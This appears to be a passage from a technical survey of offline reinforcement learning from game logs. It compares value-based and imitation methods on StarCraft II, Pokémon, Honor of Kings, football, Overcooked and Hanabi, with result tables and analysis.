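In *Honor of Kings*, the players on each team also cannot see everything their opponents see. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games Under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) extends the two-player theory to games in which each player has some private information, as in an auction. The exploitability of its pessimistic method shrinks as 1/√n, the same rate as when both players see everything.

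Hidden information can make the coverage requirement for a log easier or harder to meet, because it changes which policies form an equilibrium. In one family of games with K possible kinds of private information per player, the coverage measure is 4K when information is hidden and 4K² when both players see everything (40 and 400 for K = 10). With other logs, the measure can be larger when information is hidden.

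These results assume that the log records both players' private information, even though neither policy can use the other player's. A complete replay file from a video game might meet this condition, at least for what was on each player's screen, but a recording from one player's point of view would not. The games also last only one decision, so they leave out scouting, bluffing and working out Red 1's position from what Red 1 did a minute ago.

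## Tests on human replays: StarCraft II and Pokémon, 2021 to 2026

StarCraft II and Pokémon provide two large tests of offline learning from human matches. Both are one-on-one, so they show how human data and human opponents affect a learner without the added problem of coordinating teammates. In StarCraft II, one person gives all of an army's orders, so no teammates follow different plans and no communication between them is missing from the log.

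### StarCraft II as an offline problem

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, construct buildings and fight for control of a map, and each sees only the areas near their own units. Blizzard, the publisher, has released recordings of about 20 million games. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) took nearly 5 million of these from a narrow range of game versions and kept only games by players rated above 3,500, the top 22%. That left about 1.4 million games, or more than 30 years of play. Each game gives two records, one from each player's side.

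An average game lasts 11 minutes, or about 15,000 ticks of the game's internal clock. The researchers kept only the moments when the player acted, which leaves about 1,250 decisions per player. Each action has seven parts, including the type of order, the units that carry it out, the target, and the delay before the next action. These parts allow about 10²⁶ combinations, compared with 22 million for a hero in Hokoff. The only reward comes at the end of the game, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99995 per tick for some agents, which makes a win at the end of an average game worth about 0.47 at the start.

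The benchmark's rules forbid training on new games but allow researchers to run them to measure policies and choose settings. Most comparisons below use win rates against the strongest built-in bot that does not cheat. The researchers usually trained one model per setting, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

### Methods that failed

A plain behavior-cloning agent won 84% of its games against the bot. It took the logged player's rating as an input, which the researchers set to the highest rating during play.

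Offline Q-learning won no games. Training was very unstable, and the value estimates predicted results poorly. Double Q-learning, multi-step targets and a different network design did not help. The learner failed even though it estimated values only for the type of order and so did not have to compare all 10²⁶ actions.

More cautious methods avoided this collapse but did no better than cloning. Mathieu and colleagues tried BCQ, regularized behaviour value estimation, and two methods that use estimated values to favour some actions over others. All four won 83 to 84% of games against the bot. They also tried return conditioning, but conditioning the agent on a win seemed to have no effect. The researchers attribute this to unpredictable opponents and the method's inability to combine parts of different games. Matchmaking may also have contributed, since it typically paired players of about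 equal skill.

The results for actor-critic methods show more precisely where the trouble starts. The agent begins as a copy of the clone. For each logged action, it then changes the action's probability in proportion to

ρ × [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The bracket is positive if the position looks better after the action than before it. The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the clone, capped at 1. Suppose V rises from 0.1 to 0.3 after a logged attack. Ignoring the discount, the update is 0.2 while the two policies are equally likely to attack. If the target policy becomes a quarter as likely to attack as the clone, the update from the same row falls to 0.05.

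The researchers compared two versions of V. The first estimated how well the logged players would do from each position. The researchers trained it on final results, without bootstrapping, and then kept it fixed. The second estimated how well the target policy would do, and kept changing along with that policy. The win rate rose and stayed high with the fixed version, but rose and then fell with the changing one. ρ also dropped faster and further with the changing version, a sign that the policy was moving away from the logged actions. Stopping training early would have kept the better policy, but the researchers ruled this out because finding the right moment requires playing games.

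Fixing the values was not enough when the agent used tree search to improve its policy more than once. MuZero Unplugged, an earlier DeepMind method, learns a model of the game, uses it to look several actions ahead, and trains the policy to copy the actions that the search selects. On the StarCraft II log, this policy quickly collapsed to a few actions whose values were overestimated.

Mathieu and colleagues used the fixed values throughout. One round of search improved on the clone. They then trained a new policy on the search's choices and ran the search again from that policy. The second search played worse than both the first search and the new policy without search. The researchers think the search had begun to propose actions that were absent from the log and had inflated values.

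### One improvement that lasted

The three best agents all used one-step improvement. *StarCraft II Unplugged*, the project's 2021 workshop paper, had already found that this approach worked best.

In the table below, a gap of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, and the built-in bot has a rating of 1,000. "Worst match-up" is the agent's lowest win rate against any of the benchmark's reference opponents. (The paper's formula for this measure subtracts the win rate from one, but its scores make sense only without the subtraction.)

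| Agent | Elo | Worst match-up | Against the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with tree search during play | 1578 | 50% | 95% |
| Actor-critic, extra weighting | 1563 | 43% | 97% |
| Actor-critic | 1548 | 43% | 98% |
| Clone fine-tuned on top players' wins | 1485 | 36% | 95% |
| Clone trained for search, without search | 1425 | 30% | 92% |
| Clone | 1380 | 25% | 88% |
| Older AlphaStar clone | 1171 | 8% | 75% |
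| Older clones, one per race, fine-tuned | 1545 | 44% | 94% |
| AlphaStar after online training | 2968 | 100% | 100% |

The clone wins 88% here instead of 84% because the researchers made its choices less random during play. The "extra weighting" also uses the ratios ρ from earlier in the game. A "race" is one of the three species a player can choose, each with its own units and strengths.

The three offline agents won 90 to 93% of games against a version of the older AlphaStar clone that, like them, played all three races. Much of that margin comes from better cloning. By the Elo formula, the new plain clone should beat the older one about 77% of the time, and the best offline agent should beat the new plain clone about 76% of the time and the fine-tuned clone about 63%. The older clones with a separate network for each race come within 33 Elo points of the best offline agent, but their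 task was easier because each learned only one race.

The agents also used their value estimates only to improve the type of order and the delay, and took the units and targets from the clone. Most parts of each action therefore stayed close to human play, which probably made the agents more stable but limited how much they could improve. The fixed value network correctly predicted the winner in 72% of logged positions.

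### Filtering by rating, and memory

The log was large enough for Mathieu and colleagues to test whether a clone should learn only from the best players.

| Main training | Records | Fine-tuning | Win rate against the bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | None | 84% |
| Ratings above 6,000 | 64,894 | None | 65% |
| Ratings above 6,000, wins only | 32,447 | None | 51% |
| Ratings above 3,500 | 2,776,466 | 21,836 wins by players rated above 6,200 | 89% |

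Training only on the best players made the clone much worse, probably because the filter for ratings above 6,000 keeps just 2.3% of the records. In a separate test, a clone trained on a tenth of the records did almost as well as one trained on all of them, but clones trained on even less did much worse. Top players' games helped once the clone had learned from everyone else. Jelley and colleagues found the same pattern in *Bleeding Edge*.

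Memory had mixed effects. A clone with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, won 70% of its games against the bot, while a clone without memory won 84%, even though the LSTM clone predicted the logged players' actions better. A transformer with memory won 85%, and 89% after twice as much training, while the clone without memory had stopped improving. Mathieu and colleagues left memory out of their main agents because transformers took longer to train and needed more tuning. They did not test whether memory would have helped the value-based methods.

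### How far online training went

After online training, AlphaStar is rated 1,390 points above the best offline agent. By the Elo formula, the offline agent would win about one game in 3,000. The exact figure is unreliable because AlphaStar won almost every game against the reference opponents, and such one-sided results leave its rating very uncertain.

The gap also has several causes, since AlphaStar played new games, had a separate network for each race, and used several orders of magnitude more computing power. The comparison shows that much stronger play was possible, but not how much of the gap would close if the offline agents could play new games with their existing networks and computing budget.

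### Rebuilding Pokémon battles

In competitive Pokémon, each player brings a team of six creatures and, in the standard format, has one on the field at a time. Each turn, both players simultaneously choose one of their active creature's four moves or switch to one of the other five creatures, so each has at most nine actions. The results are partly random. In the older editions, players also start without knowing the other team, and learn its creatures and their moves only as they appear.

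People play these battles on a website called Pokémon Showdown, which stores them from a spectator's point of view. A spectator sees neither player's private information, so the logs lack much of what the players knew when they acted. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, built a system called Metamon that reconstructs each player's view in four steps:

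1. It replays the battle and notes every fact about the two teams as it comes to light.
2. It fills in whatever never appeared, using statistics on which creatures, moves and items people usually combine.
3. It goes back to the start and gives one player full knowledge of their own team, but only the public information about the opponent's.
4. It converts the result to the format that the agent will see when it plays.

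In one battle from 2018, for example, a Pokémon called Piloswine used only one move, Earthquake, so the system guessed that its other three were Avalanche, Stealth Rock and Stone Edge. For its teammate Jynx, the system guessed the item, the ability and all four moves, because the battle revealed none of them.

A wrong guess can misrepresent a player's decision. If Piloswine did not know Stone Edge, the rebuilt log shows the player choosing Earthquake over a move that was not available. Pessimism about rare actions does not correct this error, because the log contains the action the player took but lists the wrong alternatives.

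Replays can also omit a player's choices, such as the move chosen for a creature that is asleep. Grigsby and colleagues first filled these gaps with guesses from a small, early clone, and later with guesses from a more accurate one. The better guesses made no detectable difference to agents that learned values, but they improved a clone with 15 million parameters so much that it overtook one with 200 million trained on the old guesses. The smaller clone still did worse than the value-based agents. Part of value learning's apparent advantage therefore came from its ability to ignore wrong guesses in the reconstructed data.

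The system discarded battles that it could not reconstruct. The first version of the log contained 475,000 battles from 2014 to September 2024, with about 950,000 player records and 38 million decisions. Many of these battles survived only because a player saved them for study, for a tournament or for an amusing moment, so they may not be typical.

### One loss, four ways to use values

Metamon's agents use a transformer with memory of the battle so far, because each observation describes only the opponent's active creature. The reward is mostly for winning, with small amounts for damage, recovered health, harmful conditions such as sleep, and knocked-out creatures.

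At each decision, with history h and logged action a, training lowers the loss

−w(h, a) log π(a|h) − λE[Q(h, b)]

where b is an action drawn from the target policy. The first part copies the logged action with weight w. The second makes actions with high estimated values more likely, whether or not anyone in the log took them, and λ sets its strength. Several of the settings use the *advantage* A, which is the estimated value of the logged action minus the average value of the actions that the target policy would choose.

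| Setting | w | λ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 1 | 0 | Copies all logged actions equally |
| Exponential | exp(βA), within limits | 0 | Copies better actions more strongly |
| Binary | 1 if A is above 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | Copies only actions that look better than the policy's average |
| Binary with maximum Q | Same as binary | Above 0 | Also moves towards high values outside the log |

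Suppose the policy's average value in some position is 50, and the log contains a switch worth 52 and an attack worth 48. With β = 0.5, the exponential setting gives the switch a weight of 2.7 and the attack a weight of 0.37. The binary setting copies the switch and ignores the attack. If an action that nobody tried in that position is wrongly valued at 90, neither of these settings will copy it, but the last setting will pull the policy towards it.

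The value-based agents did clearly better against a smaller clone than clones of the same sizes did. The value-based agents differed little from one another, and even the last setting, which Grigsby and colleagues tested specifically to check for overestimation, caused no collapse. Performance levelled off early and did not fall during long training runs. In StarCraft II, by contrast, an actor-critic agent got worse when it kept re-estimating values for its own policy.

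### Playing against people

Grigsby and colleagues entered their agents in Showdown's public rankings, usually for 400 or more battles each. Matchmaking makes raw win rates there a poor measure of skill, so the researchers used GXE, the site's estimate of a player's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The best human players have a GXE of 74 to 90%.

The largest value-based agent trained only on human logs reached 41 to 58%, depending on which of the first four editions ("generations") of Pokémon it played, and was about as good as an intermediate player. The best agent trained on both human logs and games between programs reached 64 to 80%, which put it in the top tenth of active players. Its rating in Generation 1, where it reached 80%, later fell because strong players were competing in a tournament under new accounts.

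The agents sometimes made nonsensical choices in long battles, particularly when the opponent had a rare team or an uncommon strategy, as one would expect from distributional shift. The small rewards also led the agents to prolong clearly lost battles by repeatedly healing their Pokémon.

### Why realistic self-play was less useful

The researchers ran games between finished agents, added those games to the log, and trained again. Training was still offline in a looser sense, but the added games were new play, so the results that use them are not evidence of what a fixed human log can do.

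The first added games were deliberately unrealistic. Various agents played each other with unusual teams, such as ones that opened with a rarely used Pokémon. An agent could learn the effects of moves from these games without confusing program opponents with human ones, because the first few turns usually showed which kind of game it was in.

They then tested whether this precaution was necessary. Starting from an agent called SyntheticRL-V1, they added 2 million records of the agent playing recent versions of itself with realistic teams. After further training on the larger log, the new agent beat SyntheticRL-V1 in 59 to 64% of games. A control given the same amount of extra training on the old log won only 48 to 54%, so the new games explain the difference. But the improvement was inconsistent against people. The researchers concluded from recordings of the battles that the agent was playing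 as though its opponent were SyntheticRL-V1.

This could happen because the log had about 950,000 human records and 2 million realistic self-play records. If ordinary openings were equally common in both, only 32% of the games with such an opening had a human opponent. Suppose people respond to some threat by switching creatures 70% of the time, while SyntheticRL-V1 does so 20% of the time. Opponents in those games would then switch about 36% of the time overall, so the agent would prepare for an attack when a person would probably switch. It could correct this as the opponent's habits became clearer, but by then it might have lost a creature.

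The agent may also have learned a best response to SyntheticRL-V1, and the experiment does not distinguish this explanation from confusion about who the opponent is.

Grigsby and colleagues returned to SyntheticRL-V1 and added 2 million records with unusual teams and more varied opponents. Their final agent, SyntheticRL-V2, used this larger log and 50,000 new human battles. It also learned values by predicting which of 96 ranges the return would fall into, instead of predicting a single number. This made the binary setting copy a much smaller share of the logged actions. The researchers suggest this may have helped, because most of the log now came from programs that played like beginners or intermediate players. But they changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

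### The PokéAgent Challenge

*The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition that gave many other teams the same kind of data. The organisers released over 4 million reconstructed records of human play and 18 million records of programs playing each other. Programs competed in Generation 1 and in Generation 9, which has many more possible Pokémon teams. Competitors who built on the organisers' trained agents took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournaments.

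PA-Agent won the Generation 1 tournament, taking the final by 50 games to 28. Its developers first trained on human battles only, then six times collected games between their models and retrained. Over those rounds, they cut the human share of the data from 100% to 10% to avoid copying poor decisions. They also tested many teams of Pokémon and kept those that won more than 60% of their games. The tournament result does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the teams.

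FoulPlay, which won the Generation 9 final by 50 games to 14, uses human replays and usage statistics to guess the opponent's hidden moves and items, not to estimate action values. It narrows these guesses during the battle. For example, if an opponent's attack does more damage than one version of a creature could manage, FoulPlay can rule that version out. It looks ahead with tree search and scores positions with a formula that its developer wrote.

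Both winners beat other programs, so their wins don't show how well they would do against people. In 2026, Karten and colleagues described their own strongest agents as competitive with top human players but not superhuman.

### Successors in 2026

The agents have improved since then, mainly through more games between programs. The table gives each agent's estimated chance of beating a randomly chosen human player.

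| Agent | Gen 1 | Gen 2 | Gen 3 | Gen 4 | Gen 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntheticRL-V2 | 77% | 68% | 64% | 66% | – |
| Kakuna | 82% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 71% |
| TaurosV0 | 83% | – | – | – | – |

According to the documentation for UT-Austin-RPL's *Metamon*, almost all of the improvement came from large and varied sets of games between programs. Kakuna's extra training used 7 million records from agents that chose their actions more randomly than usual. These records added examples of inferior actions and their consequences, which competent human play lacks. The developers also gave human battles less weight. TaurosV0, from May 2026, specialises in Generation 1, and a version that combines several models has held first place in the human rankings.

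The same documentation reports matches among the project's own agents. Averaged over the first four generations and two sets of teams, the 200-million-parameter value-based agent trained only on human battles scored 36.5%. The 15-million-parameter clone with the better guesses for missing actions scored 34.5%, and Kakuna scored 67.4%. The first two agents differ in size and data labels as well as method, and most of their opponents had trained on self-play. Even so, value learning on the human log seems to have improved little on good cloning, and training on games between programs seems to have helped much more.

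UT-Austin-RPL now recommends training an agent first on human replays, then fine-tuning it on its own games. Those games do not require reconstructing what the players knew, so fine-tuning on them also corrects errors in the reconstructed replays.

### Two creatures at a time

In Pokémon's official tournaments, two people play against each other, each with two creatures on the field, and each person chooses a joint action for their pair. *VGC-Bench* (2026) provides human logs and baseline agents for this format, and describes the resulting growth in possible actions as a combinatorial explosion.

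In *PokaiTrainer*, Yu (2026) first trained an agent to imitate the players in 122,804 human replays. The agent then improved through 32 rounds of self-play, searching for an approximate equilibrium at every decision. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against people and had a GXE of 72 to 74%. The original imitation agent, given the same search, won only 19.5% of its games against the final agent. Yu did not train a version without imitation first, so it is unknown how much the human replays contributed to the final agent.

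Pairs of actions were much harder to predict than single actions. To save time, the search considers only 16 joint actions that the opponent might take. This shortlist contained an individual creature's action 97% of the time, but the opponent's actual pair of actions only 64% of the time. Team logs have the same gap between individual and joint actions, though here one person chose both actions.

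Ordinary win rates also didn't reveal a serious weakness in one version of the agent. When Yu replaced the equilibrium method with a simpler search rule, the two versions were almost even, with the simpler one winning 51.7% of games. Yu then tested both against an opponent that knew the agent's strategy and the hidden facts of the battle. This opponent won 83.6% of games against the simpler version and 49.6% against the original.

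Even with new play, the value network overestimated early positions after all 32 rounds, and further training did not help. Yu suspects that chance is the main reason, since a single result is weak evidence of a position's value when each turn can have hundreds of outcomes.

### Why the two games gave different results

At first sight, value learning struggled in StarCraft II and succeeded in Pokémon. But the two tests differed in many ways.

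| | StarCraft II | Pokémon, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions per decision | About 10²⁶ | At most 9 |
| Decisions per player per game | About 1,250 | About 40 |
| Logged human decisions | 3.5 billion | 38 million |
| Logged players | Top 22% | All levels |
| Reward | Win or loss | Mostly win or loss, with small rewards during play |
| Memory | None in the main agents | Most or all of the battle |
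| Values in the best agents | Fixed estimates for the logged players | Re-estimated for the new policy |
| Added games between programs | None | Up to 4 million records |
| Main opponents | Programs | People |

The number of actions may explain why re-estimating values failed in StarCraft II but not in Pokémon. With Pokémon's nine actions, a learner has far fewer untested options whose values it could overestimate. However, the Q-learning agent in StarCraft II failed even though it estimated values only for the type of order. Game length may also matter, because errors can accumulate over about 30 times as many decisions in StarCraft II. Neither research team varied the number of actions or the game length on its own.

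The amount of human data alone cannot explain the better results in Pokémon, since the StarCraft II log had about 90 times as many decisions. But those decisions covered a far smaller share of the possible actions, so the larger log may still have had worse coverage. Memory may also explain the difference, but neither project shows whether it makes value learning more stable, because Mathieu and colleagues compared types of memory only for clones and all of Metamon's main agents had memory.

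The contrast is smaller for agents that learned only from human logs. In StarCraft II, value learning produced a moderate gain over a well-trained clone. In Pokémon, it beat clones trained on the same labels, but much of that advantage disappeared when a clone had better labels. The highest-rated agents in both games also trained on newly played games.

It is less clear how much those agents still depend on human logs. Grigsby and colleagues kept the human battles in the training data of every agent they reported, and online AlphaStar also began by imitating people. None of these projects has reported training the same network with the same computing budget on human logs alone, on self-play alone, and on both, then testing all three versions against people. Such an experiment could separate the effects of the two data sources.

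## Tests in team video games, 2021 to 2026

In a team game, unlike in StarCraft II or Pokémon, a learner must choose several players' actions at once or work with teammates it does not control. The two main tests of whole team matches, one in *Honor of Kings* and one in a football game, used logs of play by programs rather than by people. Logs of human play exist for several other team games, but most studies that use them either train a learner to imitate the players or involve no opponents.

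### Three against three in *Honor of Kings*

Qu and colleagues made Hokoff's logs with nine programs that had learned through online play, which they ranked from level 0 to level 8. Most logs contain 1,000 matches. The opponents are at level 1 in the easier logs and level 7 in the harder ones. The poor logs record teams weaker than those opponents, the medium logs record teams equal to them, and the expert logs record stronger teams. The mixed logs combine all three in equal parts.

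The researchers trained each method three times on each log, then tested it against opponents of the same level. The table gives win rates in percent, with the standard deviation across the three training runs. The independent methods learn separate values for each hero, while centralised ICQ learns a value for the whole team.

| Log | Logged team | Clone | Independent CQL | Independent ICQ | Centralised ICQ | OMAR |
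|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, poor | 16 | 10 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | 12 ± 2 | 12 ± 4 | 2 ± 1 |
| Easier, medium | 50 | 48 ± 1 | 40 ± 3 | 45 ± 1 | 38 ± 16 | 23 ± 3 |
| Easier, expert | 82 | 52 ± 3 | 84 ± 6 | 65 ± 12 | 61 ± 9 | 39 ± 16 |
| Easier, mixed | 49 | 35 ± 25 | 46 ± 12 | 44 ± 19 | 24 ± 16 | 17 ± 20 |
| Harder, poor | 18 | 16 ± 3 | 12 ± 3 | 17 ± 2 | 12 ± 3 | 8 ± 4 |
| Harder, medium | 50 | 38 ± 5 | 31 ± 2 | 40 ± 8 | 20 ± 6 | 23 ± 7 |
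| Harder, expert | 83 | 65 ± 1 | 67 ± 4 | 67 ± 2 | 52 ± 10 | 35 ± 17 |
| Harder, mixed | 51 | 32 ± 14 | 30 ± 10 | 34 ± 8 | 23 ± 8 | 16 ± 17 |

No method in the table clearly beat the team that produced its training log. Independent CQL came closest, scoring 84% on the easier expert log, where the logged team scored 82%. It scored much higher than cloning on that log, almost the same on the harder expert log, and lower on both medium logs.

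Small differences in these results mean little. Each trained team played 150 test matches, so chance in those matches alone gives the average of three runs a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Differences between training runs added much more variation. On one log with teammates of mixed ability, independent ICQ won an average of 42% of its matches, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. Three runs with win rates of 4%, 42% and 80% would give those figures.

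The independent version of ICQ did better than the centralised one on 23 of Hokoff's 25 three-player tests and tied on the other two. Qu and colleagues suggest that the centralised version divided credit poorly among heroes with different roles and rewards. Another possible reason is that the same program controlled all three heroes in most logged teams, so the logs may contain few of the incompatible plans that make a joint value useful. Human teams could produce many such plans.

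OMAR's poor results are weak evidence about its central idea, a wider search for good joint plans. Its published code did not work with discrete actions, so Qu and colleagues wrote their own version. They attribute the failure to TD3, the continuous-action method OMAR was built on, and report that OMAR improved when they replaced TD3 with advantage-weighted cloning. TD3+BC failed in the same way in the one-against-one mode, winning 3% of matches after training on the easier expert log.

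The researchers' method did better than independent CQL on all eight logs in the table, though often by only about a point. It uses a mixing network to combine the values of the five parts of one hero's action, but treats the three heroes independently. Its win rate was 85% on the easier expert log and 70% on the harder one.

Offline methods fell further short in the one-against-one mode than in the team mode. On the easier expert log for one-against-one, the program whose play was logged won 88% of its matches and the best offline method won 67%. Qu and colleagues think the team mode may be more forgiving because two heroes can keep fighting after the third dies.

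### Uneven teammates and unfamiliar matches

People on the same team often differ in skill. To imitate this, Qu and colleagues made logs in which one randomly chosen hero on each team was much weaker or much stronger than the rest.

| Teammates in the log | Clone | Independent CQL | CQL with communication | CQL with mixing network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal (easier, medium) | 48 ± 1 | 40 ± 3 | 47 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 |
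| One weak | 11 ± 15 | 24 ± 17 | 33 ± 6 | 55 ± 5 |
| One strong | 36 ± 9 | 57 ± 4 | 52 ± 10 | 72 ± 7 |

Qu and colleagues conclude that a weak teammate disrupts offline learning and a strong one helps it. The table supports this for independent CQL, but the behaviour-cloned agent did worse with either kind of teammate. It may have blended two styles of play without learning when to use each, whereas a value learner can favour the stronger hero's moves.

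Both teams in the log had a strong player, so each won half its matches against the other. The test opponents were at level 1 and apparently had no strong player, so the 72% does not show that the team played better than the teams in its log.

In other tests, a clone trained only on the three default heroes had to control different ones, and it won 17% of its matches. The programs that produced the logs won 74% with the new heroes, and a clone trained on those matches won 57%, so much of the first clone's failure came from missing data.

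The clone also won less often against unfamiliar enemy heroes, 21% instead of 48%, mostly because the match-up was harder. The logged programs themselves won only 26% against those heroes. Training on matches against them did not help, as the resulting clone won 9%.

Another log recorded a level-8 program winning 94% of its matches against opponents at levels 1, 4 and 7. Qu and colleagues tested teams trained on this log against level 8, which was not among the logged opponents. A perfect copy of the program would win half of these matches, but the clone won 28% and independent ICQ won 31%. With the harder medium log, a perfect copy would also win half the time, but the test opponents were ones that appeared in the log. The clone won 38% of those matches and independent ICQ won 40%. The two logs differ in other ways, but the comparison fits the earlier warning that a policy can depend on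 the opponents in its log.

The methods did well in a task with no opponents, where the three heroes only had to collect gold within a time limit. Trained on 100 expert games, cloning, independent CQL and independent ICQ scored 1.01, 1.00 and 1.03, against 1.04 for the logged team. The task is also much simpler than a match, so the lack of opponents may not be the only reason the methods did better here.

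### A football team from one player's log

In Google Research Football, a simulated football game, a program can control one player at a time or the whole team. *TiKick* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tried to learn whole-team control from a log of single-player control. The log recorded 21,947 matches that WeKick, the program that won the game's 2020 competition, played against itself. WeKick controlled one player on each side, usually the one nearest the ball, and the game's built-in rules moved the others.

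A clone that applies WeKick's behaviour to all ten outfield players sends them all after the ball. Huang and colleagues therefore added an action that means "do what the built-in rules would do", and used it to label the nine players that WeKick was not controlling. About nine in ten labels were then this action, so the clone learned to choose almost nothing else. They corrected this in steps and tested each version in 500 matches against the built-in team.

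| Method | Won | Drew | Lost | Average goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 0% | 25.8% | 74.2% | −1.5 |
| Clone | 83.4% | 11.2% | 5.4% | 2.1 |
| Plus weights that offset the imbalance | 89.0% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 2.7 |
| Plus a penalty if WeKick's player uses the built-in action | 92.6% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 3.1 |
| Plus removal of low-reward matches | 93.0% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 2.8 |
| Plus advantage weighting | 94.4% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 3.1 |

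Better labels and weights account for most of the improvement. Only the last step uses a learned value network, giving more weight to actions in matches that went better than the network predicted. That step added 1.4 points to the win rate, about as much as expected from chance with 500 matches, and the share of losses rose slightly.

CQL's failure is hard to interpret because it did well on some Hokoff logs, and Huang and colleagues gave it the same general settings as the clones instead of tuning it separately. The final team's success doesn't show that ten players can learn teamwork from such a log. WeKick controlled only one player per side, so the log has no examples of ten learned players working together. The old rules also handle much of the team's positioning through the built-in action.

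In *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) used logs of the built-in, program-controlled goalkeeper to start the online training of a better one for *EA SPORTS FC 25*.

### Imitating human teams

*Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (Durst, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes MLMove, a program trained on 123 hours of professional team play in *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. MLMove plays a practice mode on one map, in which up to three players guard a bomb and up to four try to defuse it within 40 seconds. A transformer chooses how every player moves, and hand-written rules handle aiming and shooting.

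MLMove learns only by imitation, and Durst and colleagues note that playing like an expert is a different objective from playing to win. Human judges rated its movement 16 to 59% higher for human-likeness than that of the game's own bots and of bots scripted by experts. When MLMove played against itself, the players' positions, lifetimes and kill locations resembled those in professional matches.

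The study's recordings leave out some of the reasons for players' actions, including what they could see and what they told each other, so Durst and colleagues added inputs that approximate both. The model predicts all players' moves in parallel, which could in principle produce mismatched plans. But it chooses again every eighth of a second using everyone's new positions, so players may be able to correct a mismatch quickly.

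Jelley and colleagues went beyond imitation in *Bleeding Edge*, but they did not use offline value learning. Their data consisted of 71,940 recordings of individual players in human matches, about 9,875 hours in all. The model trained to imitate these players received only one player's screen as input, covering about the last three seconds. It often failed to reach a launch pad until it was trained further on selected recordings.

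They attribute many of the first clone's failures to distributional shift. The log covered 13 characters and usually included earlier play, but each test used one character and started with an empty memory.

The next step was *preference tuning*, which uses comparisons between attempts to train a model that scores them. The agent made 2,400 new attempts, of which 1,000 were for training. A fixed rule ranked attempts that reached a chosen launch pad above those that didn't, and faster arrivals above slower ones. After about 100 comparisons, the scoring model matched the rule's rankings more than 90% of the time on other attempts. The agent then practised for 9,600 more attempts, with the model's scores as rewards, and learned to reach the chosen pad consistently. The improvement therefore depended on new play, and the task still involved no teamwork.

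### Learning to work with a person

*Overcooked* provides a more direct test of offline value learning from human teamwork. In this cooperative game, two players gather ingredients, cook soup and deliver it. For *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) recorded 20 games between people with the usual goal. In five more games, one player also earned a small reward for putting ingredients on counters, without the partner knowing.

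Hong and colleagues then changed the rewards in the log to create new tasks. In one, a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it, and in another, if it contained only tomatoes. They trained CQL on the relabelled log and paired the resulting agent with ten people, for 30 games per method and kitchen.

CQL scored higher than a behavior-cloning agent, a second one trained on the ten best games, and a program trained by self-play with many partners. In one game, the CQL agent put a plate near its partner, who dropped an onion and used the plate to serve the soup. Nobody in the log had done this on purpose, but some players had put down plates they had picked up by mistake, and others had picked up plates that were nearby. CQL combined these behaviors as it can combine parts of different matches, though here one of the behaviors was another person's reaction.

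In a second experiment, the agent also estimated what its partner was trying to do. A network summarised the partner's recent behaviour in a few numbers, which CQL used as part of the state. The agent learned to block the way to the onions while its partner was heading there, and to return to its own work once the partner turned to the tomatoes. It did better than both ordinary CQL and CQL with a plain record of recent steps.

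Hong and colleagues checked whether this agent was just better at the cooking task. They paired all the methods with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, and the methods scored about the same, so the agent's advantage with people probably came from changing what those people did. They also report that rewards were higher in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence, because nobody can deliver a soup until the first one has cooked.

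These results come from a log of human play and tests with real people, which are rarely combined. However, *Overcooked* has only six actions per player, and the same ten people tested every method. The game also has no opponents, and a partner has no reason to exploit the agent's habits.

### Hanabi and the missing failures

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The best score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes scores zero. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released 3,079 games between people and kept private a log of more than 147,000. They used the private log to build human-like test partners, first cloning human play and then training the clones through self-play with a penalty for departing from the cloned behavior. The table gives average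 scores with those partners, not with people.

| Method | Human games | New play in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | Released log | No | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Clone improved by self-play | Released log | Yes | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Best response to a clone | Released log | Yes | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Ordinary self-play | None | Yes | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Off-belief learning | None | Yes | 21.04 | – |

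The clone had the lowest score in both settings, but it predicted people's moves better than the other methods in the table. Off-belief learning, which is designed for play with unfamiliar partners, used no human games and had the highest two-player score.

Players in the released games averaged more than 23 points, and no game scored below 13. The log therefore has no examples of a team losing all its points through three mistakes. A clone that makes one mistake may soon reach a position that is not in its training data.

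Training clones on the private log, which had far more data, helped in two-player games but not enough in three-player games. Playing with copies of themselves, the clones scored an average of about 19 with two players. With three, they averaged 5 to 7 and scored zero in 66 to 76% of games. After self-play training, they scored zero in less than 1% of games.

Human data can still help when a learner can also play the game. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports that two agents built with human games, one of them a best response to a clone of human play, outperformed human experts at playing with unfamiliar partners. But none of these Hanabi methods shows how well value learning would work with the human log alone.

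### Values from human matches between teams

A search up to December 2026 for studies that learn values from human logs of team matches found only one large example. The search covered arena games, shooters, Rocket League, bridge and Guandan, a Chinese card game for two pairs. In Rocket League, a game of football with cars, it found agents that learned online, such as the one in *Lucy-SKG* (2023). The Guandan programs in *Mastering the Game of Guandan with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Regulating* (2024) and *DanZero+* (2023) also learned online, and people served only as test opponents in *DanZero+*. The search found no offline study of bridge.

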